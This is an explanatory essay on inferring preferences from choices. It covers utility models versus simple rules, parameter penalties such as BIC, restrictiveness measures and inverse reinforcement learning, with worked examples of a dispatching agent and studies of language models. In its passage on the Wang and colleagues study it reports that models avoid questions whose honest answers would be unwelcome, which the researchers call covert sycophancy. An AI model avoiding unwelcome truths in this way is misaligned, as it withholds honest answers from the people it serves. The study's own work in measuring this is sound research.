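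To test whether the small gain was meaningful, Seror fitted utility models to each person, simulated choices from them and recalculated the index. For 61.5% of people, the real choices were more concentrated than choices simulated from prospect theory, at the 5% significance level. A stricter simulation that also varied which problems people faced reduced this to 22.7%. In a second dataset, the six rules added 0.006. In a third, a utility model that gave each person their own reference point for gains and losses reproduced the concentration for all but 1.4% of people.

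A few rules capture a pattern that standard utility models miss, but the pattern is small and depends on the choice problems. Seror assigns the rules after seeing the choices, and cautions that a good fit doesn't show that people used those rules. Birnbaum found that the toolbox gave no way to tell in advance which rule applies, and the index doesn't provide one either.

### Rival procedures for language models

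In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models from ten providers choose between tasks and then perform the chosen one. Each model wrote "A" or "B" on the first line of its answer and started the task below it. In the experiment on occupational tasks, the researchers cut answers off after 300 tokens, but the models had no information about this limit when they chose.

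The researchers described the choices using a Bradley–Terry model with a bonus for position. For Llama 3.3 (70B), being listed first multiplied the odds of an occupational task being chosen by 257, so the rule "take the first task" would predict most of the model's choices. Position also affected the finding that more capable models made fewer cyclic choices. When the researchers removed models with a strong position bias, the correlation between capability and cyclic choices weakened slightly for questions, from −0.67 to −0.60, and was −0.25 for occupational tasks, which was not statistically significant.

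Each of the main findings has a natural description as a utility function, but a simple procedure might produce the same choices.

| Finding | Utility description | Rival procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Models choose the shorter version more often when a task is tedious | Each token of tedious work costs more than a token of creative work | If the items have right answers, take the shorter list |
| Models prefer "leisure" questions | Leisure questions have the highest utility | Take the question whose answer you would most readily write |
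| Models avoid questions with unwelcome answers | An unwelcome truth subtracts a fixed amount of utility | Drop such questions, then choose among the rest |
| Models prefer technical and scientific work to real estate | Each sector has its own utility | Take the task you can start from the description alone |

The rival procedures in the table are hypotheses. The study tested for position bias and a plain aversion to length, but not for these procedures. As Birnbaum complained, it is easy to invent a rule that fits a known result, so each one needs a test that it could fail.

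In the first experiment, models chose between two versions of a task, one with twice as many items as the other. Some tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, writing Roman numerals and sorting words alphabetically) and others were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). Models generally favoured the shorter version more for tedious tasks, and the gap tended to be larger in more capable models. Wang and colleagues compared choices at equal output lengths, so a plain aversion to length would not explain the difference.

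But the tedious tasks also had right answers, and the prompt told models not to show their working. A model that gets 99% of conversions right would finish 80 without a mistake 45% of the time, but 160 only 20% of the time, so it might choose the shorter list to avoid mistakes. The researchers could separate the two explanations with a tedious task that has no right answer, such as making up long lists of random digits.

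For the second experiment, the researchers took 180 questions from Quora and added 20 "leisure" questions. To make these, they let models write essays about anything they liked and had Llama 3.3 (70B) invent questions that could have prompted those essays. Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to all nine other categories. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite categories typically corresponded to the favourite winning 97% of comparisons between them.

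This method makes the rival procedure especially plausible, because answering the leisure questions means writing text that models already tend to produce. A question may come from another model's essay, but that matters little because the models wrote similar essays. An annotating model labelled 84% of the 400 essays "contemplative". The leisure questions were also the only ones written by a language model, so models might have preferred their wording. The researchers tried to prevent this by telling Llama to imitate casual human questions. A better test would add questions that are easy to answer but unlike the free essays, such as a request to list the planets. If models chose those as readily, "leisure" would be a misleading name for the preference.

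The researchers also estimated how 15 features of a question affected the choice. When the honest answer to a question would be very unwelcome, the models chose an otherwise similar question instead about 86% of the time. The researchers call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids the user's displeasure by not answering. The estimate relies on each model's own labels, and it was among the estimates that changed most when the researchers instead used the labels most models agreed on.

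The two descriptions make different predictions here. In the fitted utility function, a very helpful answer adds 204 points to a question's score and an unwelcome truth subtracts 310, on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds by ten. A question with both features should therefore beat a question with neither about 35% of the time. If AI systems eliminate unwelcome questions first, the question with both features should almost never win.

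The third experiment used 180 tasks from nine sectors of GDPval, OpenAI's collection of real occupational tasks. Models agreed less about these tasks than about the questions. The median correlation between their rankings was 0.53 for sectors and 0.79 for categories of question. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that something other than the sector could explain the preferences. For example, some tasks come with reference files, which the prompt said the models would receive only later. If real estate tasks depend on such files more often, models might be avoiding incomplete tasks rather than real estate work. Counting the files that each task needs would be a simple first check.

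## Free parameters and overfitting

An analyst can nearly always improve a model's fit by adding another weight to a utility function or another step to a procedure. But part of the improvement may come from matching accidents of the sample, such as a mistake the system happened to make twice. This is called overfitting, and an overfitted model predicts new choices worse than it fits old ones. A comparison between a utility function and a procedural model is therefore fair only if it accounts for how much freedom each had to fit the data.

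### Counting parameters on both sides

A free parameter is anything in a model that the analyst sets by looking at the data. The Thurstonian model has a mean and a variance for each outcome, so N outcomes need 2N numbers. The zero point and unit are arbitrary, which leaves 2N − 2 free parameters. In their replication of *Utility Engineering*, Zhou and Ackerman had 136 to 168 outcomes in each domain, so each fit had 270 to 334 free parameters.

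The number of parameters is less worrying than it sounds because even the smallest fit used 3,542 answers, more than ten per parameter, although half of them repeated a question with the options swapped. A typical fit used about 9,100 answers.

| Model | What the analyst sets from the data | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Thurstonian, 168 outcomes | A mean and a variance for each outcome | 334 |
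| Bradley–Terry, 168 outcomes | A utility for each outcome | 167 |
| Buchanan and Foster's portfolio formula | Risk aversion and scale | 2 |
| Dispatching rule, supplied by the builder | Error rate | 1 |
| Dispatching rule, worked out from the choices | Error rate, threshold and order of cues | At least 3 |

The last two rows describe the same rule. If the builder tells the analyst that the agent compares lateness first and ignores gaps of up to two hours, the error rate is the only free parameter. But if the analyst tried several thresholds and kept the one that fit best, the threshold is also a fitted parameter, like a weight in a utility function. The priority heuristic is an intermediate case, because its inventors chose the order of its steps partly from the answers of 41 students. Those students answered different problems from the ones used in the later tests on other people's choices,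 so the order was already fixed when those tests were run.

The choice of rule is a less obvious free parameter. An analyst who tries Seror's eight rules on a system and reports the best one has used the data to choose it. The analyst has far more freedom if a different rule may apply to each choice, because "always take the left option" and "always take the right option" together cover every possible choice.

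### One rule with two scores

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is a common way to charge a model for its parameters:

BIC = −2 ln L + k ln n

L is the likelihood of the recorded choices under the best-fitting parameters, k is the number of free parameters, and n is the number of choices. A lower score is better. The first term falls as the fit improves, and the second rises with each added parameter.

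Suppose a version of the dispatching agent sometimes makes mistakes, and its jobs differ in driving distance as well as lateness and pay. An analyst records 100 choices. The two-hour rule, which ignores distance, gets 96 right. A utility function gets 97 right:

utility = pay + w × hours overdue − v × kilometres

Both models assume that the agent takes the other job with a constant probability ε. The best ε is 0.04 for the rule and 0.03 for the utility function, which gives these log-likelihoods:

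- Rule: 96 ln 0.96 + 4 ln 0.04 = −16.79
- Utility function: 97 ln 0.97 + 3 ln 0.03 = −13.47

Each parameter costs ln 100, or about 4.6. The scores in the table come from unrounded figures.

| Model | Right | −2 ln L | k | k ln n | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, with threshold and order known beforehand | 96 | 33.6 | 1 | 4.6 | 38.2 |
| Utility function, with w, v and ε fitted | 97 | 26.9 | 3 | 13.8 | 40.8 |
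| Rule, with threshold, order and ε fitted | 96 | 33.6 | 3 | 13.8 | 47.4 |

The utility function's extra correct prediction improves its score by 6.6 points, but the penalty for its two extra parameters is 9.2, so the rule leads by 2.6. If the analyst took the rule's threshold and order from these same 100 choices, the utility function leads by 6.6, although the rule's predictions are the same. Neither lead is overwhelming. If the two models were equally plausible initially, a lead of 2.6 corresponds to odds of about 3.6 to 1, and a lead of 6.6 to about 28 to 1.

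The BIC's penalty is meant for continuous quantities like w, but the order of the cues is a choice from a list. For such a choice, an analyst can instead treat every version of the rule as equally likely beforehand. If the other versions fit much worse than the best one, picking it from m versions adds 2 ln m to the rule's score. Twenty versions add 6.0 points, which brings the score to 44.2, still worse than the utility function's. Even four versions add 2.8, which is more than the rule's original lead. So an analyst who tried only four thresholds and reported the best as if it were the only one tried would have favored the wrong model.

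Counting too many parameters is also a mistake. The formula has no weight on pay because multiplying all the weights by the same number would leave every predicted choice unchanged. If the jobs differed only in lateness and pay, the utility function would have just two parameters, w and ε. With 97 choices right, its BIC would be 36.2, and it would beat the rule from the start. An analyst who also counted a weight on pay would get 40.8 and wrongly prefer the rule.

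Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, had to make similar decisions with real data. They asked language models how happy or unhappy various gains and losses would make them, and had them choose between 50:50 gambles and sure amounts. They tested whether the ratings helped predict the choices. Their ratings-based model put separate weights on a gamble's gain, its loss and the sure amount. In a second study, the alternative to gambling was always no change, so the third weight multiplied zero and they counted only two weights.

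The result of their comparison also depended on whether they fitted prospect theory to all the simulated participants together or to each one separately. They ran Kimi K2.5 as 30 separate simulated participants, each of which made 45 choices with its earlier answers in the prompt. The ratings-based model had a BIC of 984.8, far better than the 1,393.3 for one version of prospect theory fitted to all 30 together. But simulated participants might differ in their tastes, as people can. When the researchers fitted prospect theory to each one separately, using 90 parameters in all, its BIC was 819.4, better than that of the ratings-based model.

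In that score, the penalty for each participant's three parameters is based on that participant's own 45 choices. Basing it on all 1,350 choices would raise the score to about 1,126, and the ratings would win instead. Marks and Vollberg's version is easier to defend, because the other 29 participants' choices carry no information about a given participant's parameters. Still, a reader who saw only which model won would not know that the result depended on n, the number of choices used in the penalty.

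### What held-out accuracy tests

An analyst can avoid much of the work of counting parameters by fitting the model to some of the choices and testing it on the rest. A parameter that only matches accidental patterns in the fitted choices doesn't help predict the held-out ones. If the analyst adjusts the model after seeing the result, the held-out choices have helped to shape it and no longer test it independently.

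However, the difficulty of the test depends on how much the held-out choices differ from those used for fitting. Zhou and Ackerman held out 5% of the pairs in each domain. In the religion domain, each of the 168 outcomes appeared in 167 pairs, of which about eight were held out and the rest were available for fitting. The utility model had therefore already been fitted to many other comparisons involving each outcome in a held-out pair. Its high accuracy shows that each language model ranked the outcomes in its set consistently, but not that the utilities would predict choices between new outcomes.

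A Thurstonian fit has no utility for a new outcome, so testing predictions about new outcomes would require a formula that computes utility from attributes, such as the species and the number saved. The researchers had a pool of 1,548 outcomes about saving animals and fitted utilities to only 156, so they could have tested such a formula on choices among the rest.

The dispatching agent shows that an easy held-out test can mislead. The formula pay + 10 × hours overdue would predict every held-out pair from the earlier menu, which had no gaps of one or two hours, but would fail on the two-hour gap that the analyst added later.

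### What would a one-line rule score?

Held-out accuracy also needs to be compared with that of a simpler rule. For outcomes that save lives, the obvious choice is "save more lives", which has no fitted parameters. Its accuracy depends on how the outcomes are made up. Suppose the 168 religion outcomes combined 12 religions with 14 different numbers of lives. Two outcomes would then have the same number in 924 of the 14,028 pairs, or 6.6%. If a system always saved more lives when the numbers differed, the rule would predict all of those choices correctly and, by guessing, half of the rest, for an accuracy of 96.7%. A 334-parameter fit with an accuracy of 98.6% would then improve on the rule by about two percentage points.

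Those two points could still matter. Pairs with equal numbers differ only in religion, so they show whether a model favours one religion over another. They are too small a share of the total to affect overall accuracy much, so an analyst who wants to know whether the fitted utilities capture favouritism should report accuracy on those pairs separately.

The rule would do worse for animals. Kimi K2.5's utilities ranked saving two humans just above saving 60 African elephants, and Qwen3.6 Plus ranked saving 60 cockroaches among its three worst outcomes. For policies, a plausible rule is "take the more left-wing policy". Five of the seven models ranked expanding the US Child Tax Credit in their top three, and five ranked a total ban on abortion last. To test this rule fairly, someone would have to label each policy's political position before seeing the models' choices.

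A system's habits can also make accuracy look better than it is. In Marks and Vollberg's first study, an expected-utility model predicted 71.9% of GPT-4o mini's choices correctly. But the model took the gamble about 68% of the time, so always guessing "gamble" would have done nearly as well. McFadden's pseudo-R² corrects for this by comparing log-likelihoods:

pseudo-R² = 1 − (ln L of the model / ln L of the base rate)

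The base rate here is a model that gives the system the same probability of taking every gamble, equal to how often it gambles overall. A score of 0 means no improvement on the base rate, and a score near 1 means nearly perfect prediction.

| Language model | Always guessing its more common choice | Expected utility: accuracy | Expected utility: pseudo-R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | about 50% | 88.4% | 0.767 |
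| GPT-4o mini | about 68% | 71.9% | 0.004 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 75% | 59.2% | −0.173 |

For GPT-4o mini, expected utility predicts choices hardly better than its overall rate of gambling does. Prospect theory raises accuracy only to 74.6% but raises pseudo-R² to 0.203. Accuracy counts only whether a prediction falls on the right side of 50%, whereas pseudo-R² is based on likelihood, which also depends on the probability assigned to each choice. For Llama 4 Maverick, the ratings-based model had the best BIC of all the models, but its accuracy was 74.9%, about the same as always guessing "sure amount".

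Ties can distort accuracy too. In the second study, the models decided whether to buy a stock that was equally likely to rise by one percentage or fall by another. When asked about each stock separately, GPT-5 nano bought whenever the possible rise was larger and declined otherwise, including in all 184 cases where the two were equal. An expected-value model gives exactly a 50% probability of buying in those cases, which the researchers' scoring counted as a prediction to buy. The expected-value model was therefore only 86.4% accurate, although it predicted every other choice correctly.

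Prospect theory got all 1,350 choices right by adding a slight aversion to losses. The rule "buy only if the expected value is positive", with a default choice for ties, also got them all right. With an error rate as its only parameter, the rule has a BIC of 7.2. Even if the analyst chose the default from three options after seeing the data, that adds only 2.2. The best version of prospect theory scored 43.2, and three parameters alone would have added 21.6 to the BIC, however well the theory fitted. Marks and Vollberg themselves warn against interpreting the loss-aversion estimate here, since any value slightly above neutral reproduces the choices.

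### Could the model have fitted anything?

Parameter counts treat all parameters alike, but one can allow a model to fit almost any behaviour while another barely changes its predictions. Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026), in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, measure this freedom directly. They build on earlier work by Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, and use two measures together. Completeness describes how well a model predicts real behaviour:

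completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − benchmark error)

The baseline is a crude model that any sensible model should beat, and the benchmark is a flexible statistical method that represents the best achievable prediction. If their errors are 100 and 50, a model with an error of 60 has a completeness of (100 − 60)/(100 − 50), or 0.8. A model that predicts worse than the baseline has negative completeness.

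Restrictiveness describes how badly the model fits simulated behaviour that it wasn't built for:

restrictiveness = average model error on simulated behaviour / average baseline error on the same behaviour

A model that could have fitted any behaviour scores near 0, so its good fit to real data means little. A model that fits arbitrary behaviour no better than the baseline scores near 1, so a good fit to real data would be surprising unless the model captured a real pattern in the data.

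Both measures are easy to calculate for the dispatching agent's original jobs. Three pairs allow eight patterns of picks, which can serve as the simulated behaviour. The baseline is a coin toss, which gets 1.5 of the three picks wrong on average. The next table shows how closely each model can match the eight patterns and, separately, the agent's actual cycle.

| Model | Patterns fitted exactly | Average misses over all eight | Restrictiveness | Misses on the agent's picks | Completeness |
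|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A free utility for each job | 6 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Threshold rule, with threshold and order fitted | 4 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| Pay + w × hours overdue | 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Two-hour rule, fixed beforehand | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The free utilities can match six of the eight patterns, but not the one that occurred. The two-hour rule allows only the pattern the agent produced. The fitted threshold rule also matches that pattern, but this is weaker evidence for the rule because it could have matched four of the eight, including the reverse cycle.

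Restrictiveness depends on which simulated behaviour the analyst considers. If the analyst included only patterns without cycles, the free utilities would fit all of them and have a restrictiveness of 0. Fudenberg and colleagues see this dependence as an advantage, because the analyst can remove patterns that everybody already considers absurd and ask what else the model rules out.

The researchers applied the measures to the sure amounts that people consider as good as a lottery. The real data came from 179 people who valued 25 lotteries. For the simulated data, the researchers generated 100 random ways of valuing lotteries in which the value always lay between the smaller and larger prize and never fell when the lottery improved. They gave each model a sample of lotteries with their values, then tested it on 1,000 others. The baseline prediction for every lottery was its average payoff.

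Their version of prospect theory had three parameters. One, α, bends the utility of money, and the other two turn the probability p of the larger prize into a decision weight:

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

If γ is 0.5 and δ is 1, a 5% chance gets a weight of about 19%. With α at 1, a 5% chance of €100 and nothing otherwise is then worth about €19. Lowering δ to 0.5 reduces the weight to about 10%. When δ is 1, a 50% chance has a weight of 50% whatever γ is, so letting δ vary allows patterns that γ alone can't produce.

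With 100 lotteries in each sample, the full model had a restrictiveness of 0.123. Fixing δ at 1 raised this to 0.584 and left the completeness almost unchanged. Varying δ therefore did little to improve predictions of real valuations but made the model much better at fitting invented ones, so a good fit is much more impressive in the two-parameter version.

In another comparison, the number of parameters would have been a poor guide to predictive accuracy. A version that fitted only γ was more restrictive than one that fitted α and δ, as one might expect, but it was also more complete, meaning that it predicted people's valuations better.

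### When a better fit gives worse numbers

Fudenberg and colleagues also tested models of how shoppers choose among 24 products. They fitted three standard models to simulated market shares, then checked how well the fitted models predicted cross-price elasticities, which were not used in the fitting. A cross-price elasticity is the percentage change in one product's share when another's price rises by 1%. The first two columns of results show restrictiveness, where a higher number means a larger error relative to the baseline. Completeness is calculated from real data on breakfast cereals.

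| Model | Parameters | Shares | Cross-price elasticities | Completeness on real shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 4 | 0.183 | 0.267 | 0.165 |
| Nested logit | 6 | 0.173 | 0.392 | 0.162 |
| Mixed logit | 14 | 0.140 | 0.416 | 0.167 |

The extra parameters helped the models match simulated shares but made the inferred elasticities worse. On the real data, ten additional parameters brought almost no gain. An analyst also has to infer an exchange rate between lives and money, or between pay and lateness, from fitted choices, so a better fit does not guarantee a better exchange rate.

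### Letting an AI system do the fitting

Analysts increasingly use AI systems for this kind of work, which makes free parameters harder to see. Fudenberg and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to write a program that predicts lottery valuations. In one set-up it couldn't run any code, and in the other it worked as an agent that could run code on the data for up to 20 rounds. Completeness on real valuations was nearly the same, at 0.988 for the first set-up and 0.989 for the agent. But restrictiveness was 0.328 for the first and 0.025 for the agent, which means the agent could have fitted nearly any data.

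A reader of the agent's programs would not have guessed this. On the real data, the agent always returned a compact formula from the family that includes prospect theory, but on the simulated data it chose that family only 10% of the time and otherwise found something more flexible. Counting the parameters in the final formula leaves out the search that led to it, just as counting one parameter for the dispatching rule leaves out the thresholds the analyst tried and dropped.

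High restrictiveness can also make a procedure look principled when it just learns badly. Without code, Claude's restrictiveness score rose from 0.167 with 50 lotteries to 0.389 with 200, so more data made its programs worse relative to the baseline. With 100 lotteries, only 72 of its 100 programs estimated anything numerically, and only 36 of those used the whole sample. Telling Claude that it was a data scientist reduced the score by 0.145 without much effect on completeness, so the wording of the request is also one of the model's free parameters.

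### Why a wrong but simple model can predict better

A model's expected squared error on new data has three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far the model's predictions, averaged over many repeats of the study, would be from the truth. Variance is how much its predictions would change from one sample to the next. Noise is the variation in the data that no model can predict. Adding parameters usually reduces bias and increases variance.

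Suppose a different dispatching agent does trade lateness for pay, at €8 per hour. One analyst assumes €10 without using any data. The squared error of this rate is always 4, all of it from bias. Another analyst estimates the rate from n choices, with no bias but a variance of 400/n. With 25 choices, the estimate's expected squared error is 16, so the assumed rate, though wrong, is more accurate on average. With 100 choices, the two expected errors are equal, and with 400, the estimate's is only 1.

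In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) based their case for simple rules on this trade-off. They fitted curves of increasing complexity to samples of daily temperatures in London. The more complex curves matched the sampled days better, but beyond a fairly low level of complexity they predicted the other days worse. They made the same argument for take-the-best, a rule that checks cues in order of reliability and decides by the first one that distinguishes the options. The rule ignores how the cues are related, so it has less to estimate and can predict better than more elaborate methods when the sample is small.

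This argument has less force for language models than for people. A psychologist may get a few dozen choices from each volunteer, whereas Zhou and Ackerman could collect thousands of answers from each model, and with that much data the variance of a fitted utility is small. The argument regains its force when each choice takes a long time to collect, such as when an agent has to spend hours on a task.

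Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) disputed the idea that simple rules succeed by ignoring information. In *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference Under Extreme Priors*, they proved that two heuristics, take-the-best and tallying, are limiting cases of regularised regression. Tallying weights all cues equally and counts how many favour each option.

Regression can turn into tallying if the analyst assumes beforehand that the cues have similar weights. Suppose ordinary regression estimates weights of 3 and 1 for two cues. The assumption pulls both weights towards their average, so a moderate belief in it might give 2.5 and 1.5. An infinitely strong belief makes the weights equal whatever the data, in this case 2 and 2, and adding up equally weighted cues is the same as counting them, which is tallying. Take-the-best is the limit under a different prior, which makes the regression estimate weights without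 accounting for how the cues are related.

In their simulations, priors of intermediate strength, between ordinary regression and the heuristics, gave the best predictions. They concluded that giving information less weight is better than discarding it, and that heuristics do well when their built-in assumptions suit the environment. On this view, an analyst can move continuously between weighing everything and following a simple rule by changing the strength of the prior. But if the analyst tunes that strength to the data, it is another free parameter.

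The result applies only to some procedures. Take-the-best with three yes-or-no cues makes the same choices as a weighted sum with weights of 4, 2 and 1, because the first cue outweighs the other two together. The dispatching agent's rule has no such equivalent. A weighted sum of lateness and pay gives each job one score, so it can't reproduce the agent's cycle, however strong the prior.

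## What choices alone cannot settle

Collecting more choices makes an estimate more precise, but some questions would stay open even if an analyst recorded every choice a system will ever make. A model is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out. Utility functions are not quite identifiable from choices, because their zero point and unit are arbitrary. This doesn't matter when the analyst only wants to predict one system's choices, since the predictions are the same for any zero point and unit, but other failures of identifiability are more serious.

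### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

When a system takes many steps, researchers usually describe its goal with a reward function, which assigns a number to each step. They assume the system prefers a larger total, with later rewards discounted. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer the reward function from the system's policy, meaning the action it takes, or the probability of each action, in every situation. The analyst also needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how rewards lead to actions.

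*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows which reward functions remain possible under three standard behavioural models when the analyst knows the policy perfectly. In the optimality model, the system always takes a best action. In Boltzmann rationality, the system is more likely to take better actions but sometimes takes worse ones, much as in the Bradley–Terry formula. In maximum causal entropy, the system maximises its reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

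Under the two noisy models, the policy determines the reward function except for two kinds of change. One is potential shaping, which adds amounts that cancel out over time. Suppose the dispatching agent also decides where to send a van, and gives each step's reward 90% of the weight of the previous step's. An analyst adds €9 for driving from the depot to the port, and subtracts €10 for driving back and €1 for each step spent waiting at the port. If the van returns on the next step, the €10 counts as €9, so the round trip gains nothing. If the van waits a step first, the sum is 9 − 0.9 − 8.1, again zero. The agent behaves the same with or without these amounts, so its behavior cannot show whether its reward function includes a bonus for arriving at the port.

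The other change moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without altering the average. Suppose a road is jammed half the time. A cost of €10 in a jam and nothing otherwise averages €5, the same as a cost of €5 every time. A gain of €1,000 on a clear road and a loss of €1,010 in a jam also average out to a cost of €5.

The differences between the remaining reward functions don't matter while the environment stays the same, because these functions all rank policies in the same order. Under the optimality model, however, they agree only on which policies are best. If the agent always chooses job C over jobs A and B, we learn that C is the best of the three but not how A compares with B.

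Problems arise when someone uses the reward function elsewhere. In a city where the road is jammed only 10% of the time, the three versions of the road's reward average −€1, −€5 and +€799. An assistant that used the last one would send vans down the road for no reason. Changing the discount rate causes similar problems. If each step's reward is worth 89% of the previous one's, a round trip to the port gains 10 cents. Amounts a thousand times larger, with either sign, would have fitted the original behaviour equally well, and they would make the trip gain or lose €100.

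Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale where 0 means the same ranking of policies and 1 means the opposite ranking. After any change, however small, in the discount rate or in how actions lead to outcomes, the reward functions that fitted the original behaviour can be as far as 1 apart. The only exception is that the discount rate doesn't matter in an environment where actions don't affect what happens next.

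This is a worst case. Few analysts would propose a reward of €1,000 for a clear road, and a modest limit on the size of rewards would exclude it. More varied observations also help. In the example, watching the agent choose roads in the second city would rule out at least some of the versions. According to Skalse and Abate, Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that combining several environments can reduce the ambiguity for maximum causal entropy.

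### When the behavioural model is slightly wrong

So far, we have assumed that the analyst's behavioural model is correct. In practice, it is always at least a little wrong, and some errors matter much more than others.

| Assumed model | What the policy reveals in the same environment | Errors in the model that leave this intact |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | The best policies | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | The ranking of all policies | Wrong amount of noise |
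| Maximum causal entropy | The ranking of all policies | Wrong weight on unpredictability |

The assumption of Boltzmann rationality can be less accurate if the analyst only wants to know which policies are best. It then gives the right answer for any system that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, whatever the exact probabilities.

A wrong discount rate is much more serious. Suppose the agent discounts at 0.9 but the analyst assumes 0.89. The analyst's method can't distinguish reward functions that differ by amounts that cancel at 0.89. Those amounts don't cancel at the agent's real rate, so the functions can rank policies in nearly opposite ways. Some of them must be at least about 0.5 away from the true one. Skalse and Abate show that this holds for any error in the discount rate and for any error in the assumed effects of actions. They point out that reinforcement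 learning researchers often choose discount rates rather arbitrarily, and that it can be hard to tell afterwards which rate produced a policy.

Small errors in the recorded behaviour can also reverse the inferred preference. In a Bradley–Terry model, a system that picks x over y 50.25% of the time has a utility difference of +0.01, and one that picks x 49.75% of the time has a difference of −0.01, so a recording error of half a percentage point is enough. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behavioural model can avoid this problem, but their proof concerns systems that are almost indifferent between everything. They consider such systems unlikely and suggest excluding very small reward functions. For a system with strong preferences, this result matters much less than the one on discount rates.

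The analyst can also be wrong about which options were available. Say the dispatching agent takes A over B when both are on its list. If it takes B from a list of B and C, and the analyst believes that A was also on the list, the analyst will wrongly conclude that the agent prefers B to A. Skalse and Abate cite 2020 work by Freedman and colleagues which found that such mistakes can be catastrophic for the inference.

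### Is it a goal or a mistake?

All three standard models assume that a system acts on its reward function with at most random noise. If the system may also make systematic mistakes, the analyst must infer both the reward function and the planner, which is the rule that turns the reward function into behaviour. At least two believable pairs of reward function and planner would explain the dispatching agent's cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A).

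| Goal | Planner | Mistaken picks |
|---|---|---|
| Pay + €8 per hour overdue | Overlooks lateness when the gap is two hours or less | A over B, B over C |
| Pay + €4 per hour overdue | Overlooks pay when the gap is more than two hours | C over A |

With the first goal, the jobs are worth 30, 36 and 42, so only the pick of C over A is correct. With the second, they are worth 30, 28 and 26, so only that pick is wrong. Both explanations reproduce all three picks, but an assistant correcting the agent's mistakes would change the other two picks under the first explanation and the pick of C over A under the second.

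*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that an agent's policy doesn't determine its preferences, even if we favor simpler explanations. The paper is about humans, but its theorems apply to any policy. The next table gives three ways to explain the agent's choice of A over B.

| Planner | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|
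| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Indifferent: follows the two-hour rule whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

For every pair of jobs, the rational planner's reward function gives 1 to the job the two-hour rule picks and 0 to the other. The anti-rational planner's reward function is the negative of this one. All three explanations then predict every choice the system will make, but the system wants to follow its rule if it is a rational planner, wants the opposite if it is an anti-rational planner, and wants nothing under the third explanation.

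It can be proved that any reward function can explain any policy. For any policy, there is a possible planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. That planner is compatible with every reward function, so behaviour can't rule out any of them unless the analyst assumes something about the planner.

An assistant meant to serve the system's goals therefore has no safe course of action. Suppose it must choose between two actions whose rewards lie between −1 and 1. The worst mistake is to take an action worth −1 when the other is worth 1, which loses 2. Since every reward function is possible, either action could be that mistake. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1, and no other strategy does better. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on a more general theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for any policy, some reward function makes the assistant's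 loss at least half the largest possible loss.

### Why simplicity doesn't identify the true goal

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations to complicated ones does not rule out the explanation that an agent wants the opposite of everything it does. We might expect it to, because that explanation seems contrived and a preference for simplicity usually undermines results like this.

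Here, the complexity of an explanation is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward function that fit a policy can be combined to produce that policy, so together they can't be much simpler than the policy. The three explanations in the table add only a few short instructions to the policy, so no other explanation can be much simpler than they are.

For example, the natural explanation of a chess program's moves is a planner that searches for the best move and a reward for winning. But we could also describe a planner that searches for winning moves whatever reward function it receives, and give it a reward of zero. This description is hardly any longer, because the new planner is just the natural planner with its goal built in. Or we could describe a planner that searches for the worst move, and a reward for losing. This adds only two minus signs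 to the natural explanation, so it is about as simple, even though the goal is the opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann think the sensible explanation of human choices is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify each of a person's biases. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's goals and errors would have to include the size of every such effect. They also point out that people disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument. Their claim about complexity is a conjecture, and the evidence for it is mostly qualitative.

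The conjecture has little force for the dispatching agent because the agent's natural description is one sentence long. The result about minus signs doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it is more troubling because it leaves open whether the system wants something or its opposite.

One objection is that a program's length depends on the programming language, so the true explanation could be a single character in a language designed for it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this but reply that a reasonable language should express simple operations, such as putting a minus sign in front of a function, in a few characters. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help, because the degenerate explanations run about as fast as the policy. Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward function to be similarly complex. That would exclude the three explanations in the table, but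 not a mixture that uses the indifferent planner in half of all situations and the rational one in the rest.

### Assumptions about the planner

An analyst can rule out many explanations by assuming something about the planner. Suppose the builder guarantees that the dispatching agent makes no mistakes when the gap in lateness is more than two hours. Then C must really be better than A, so 10 + 4w must be greater than 30, and avoiding an hour of delay must be worth more than €5. This rules out both the €4 explanation and the anti-rational one, provided the guarantee is true.

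Researchers have tried two ways of getting such assumptions, the first of which is to build known human biases into the planner. Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues tested many models from behavioural psychology in 2021. Wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward function, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate. This is more encouraging than the worst-case theorems, under which even a tiny error in the model can be disastrous.

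The other way is to learn the planner from data. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning the planner and the reward function in separate steps, and concluded, according to Skalse and Abate, that the approach has significant practical challenges. It also requires assumptions, because the analyst needs something to separate the planner from the goal, such as examples in which the goal is already known, or a starting assumption that the system is roughly rational.

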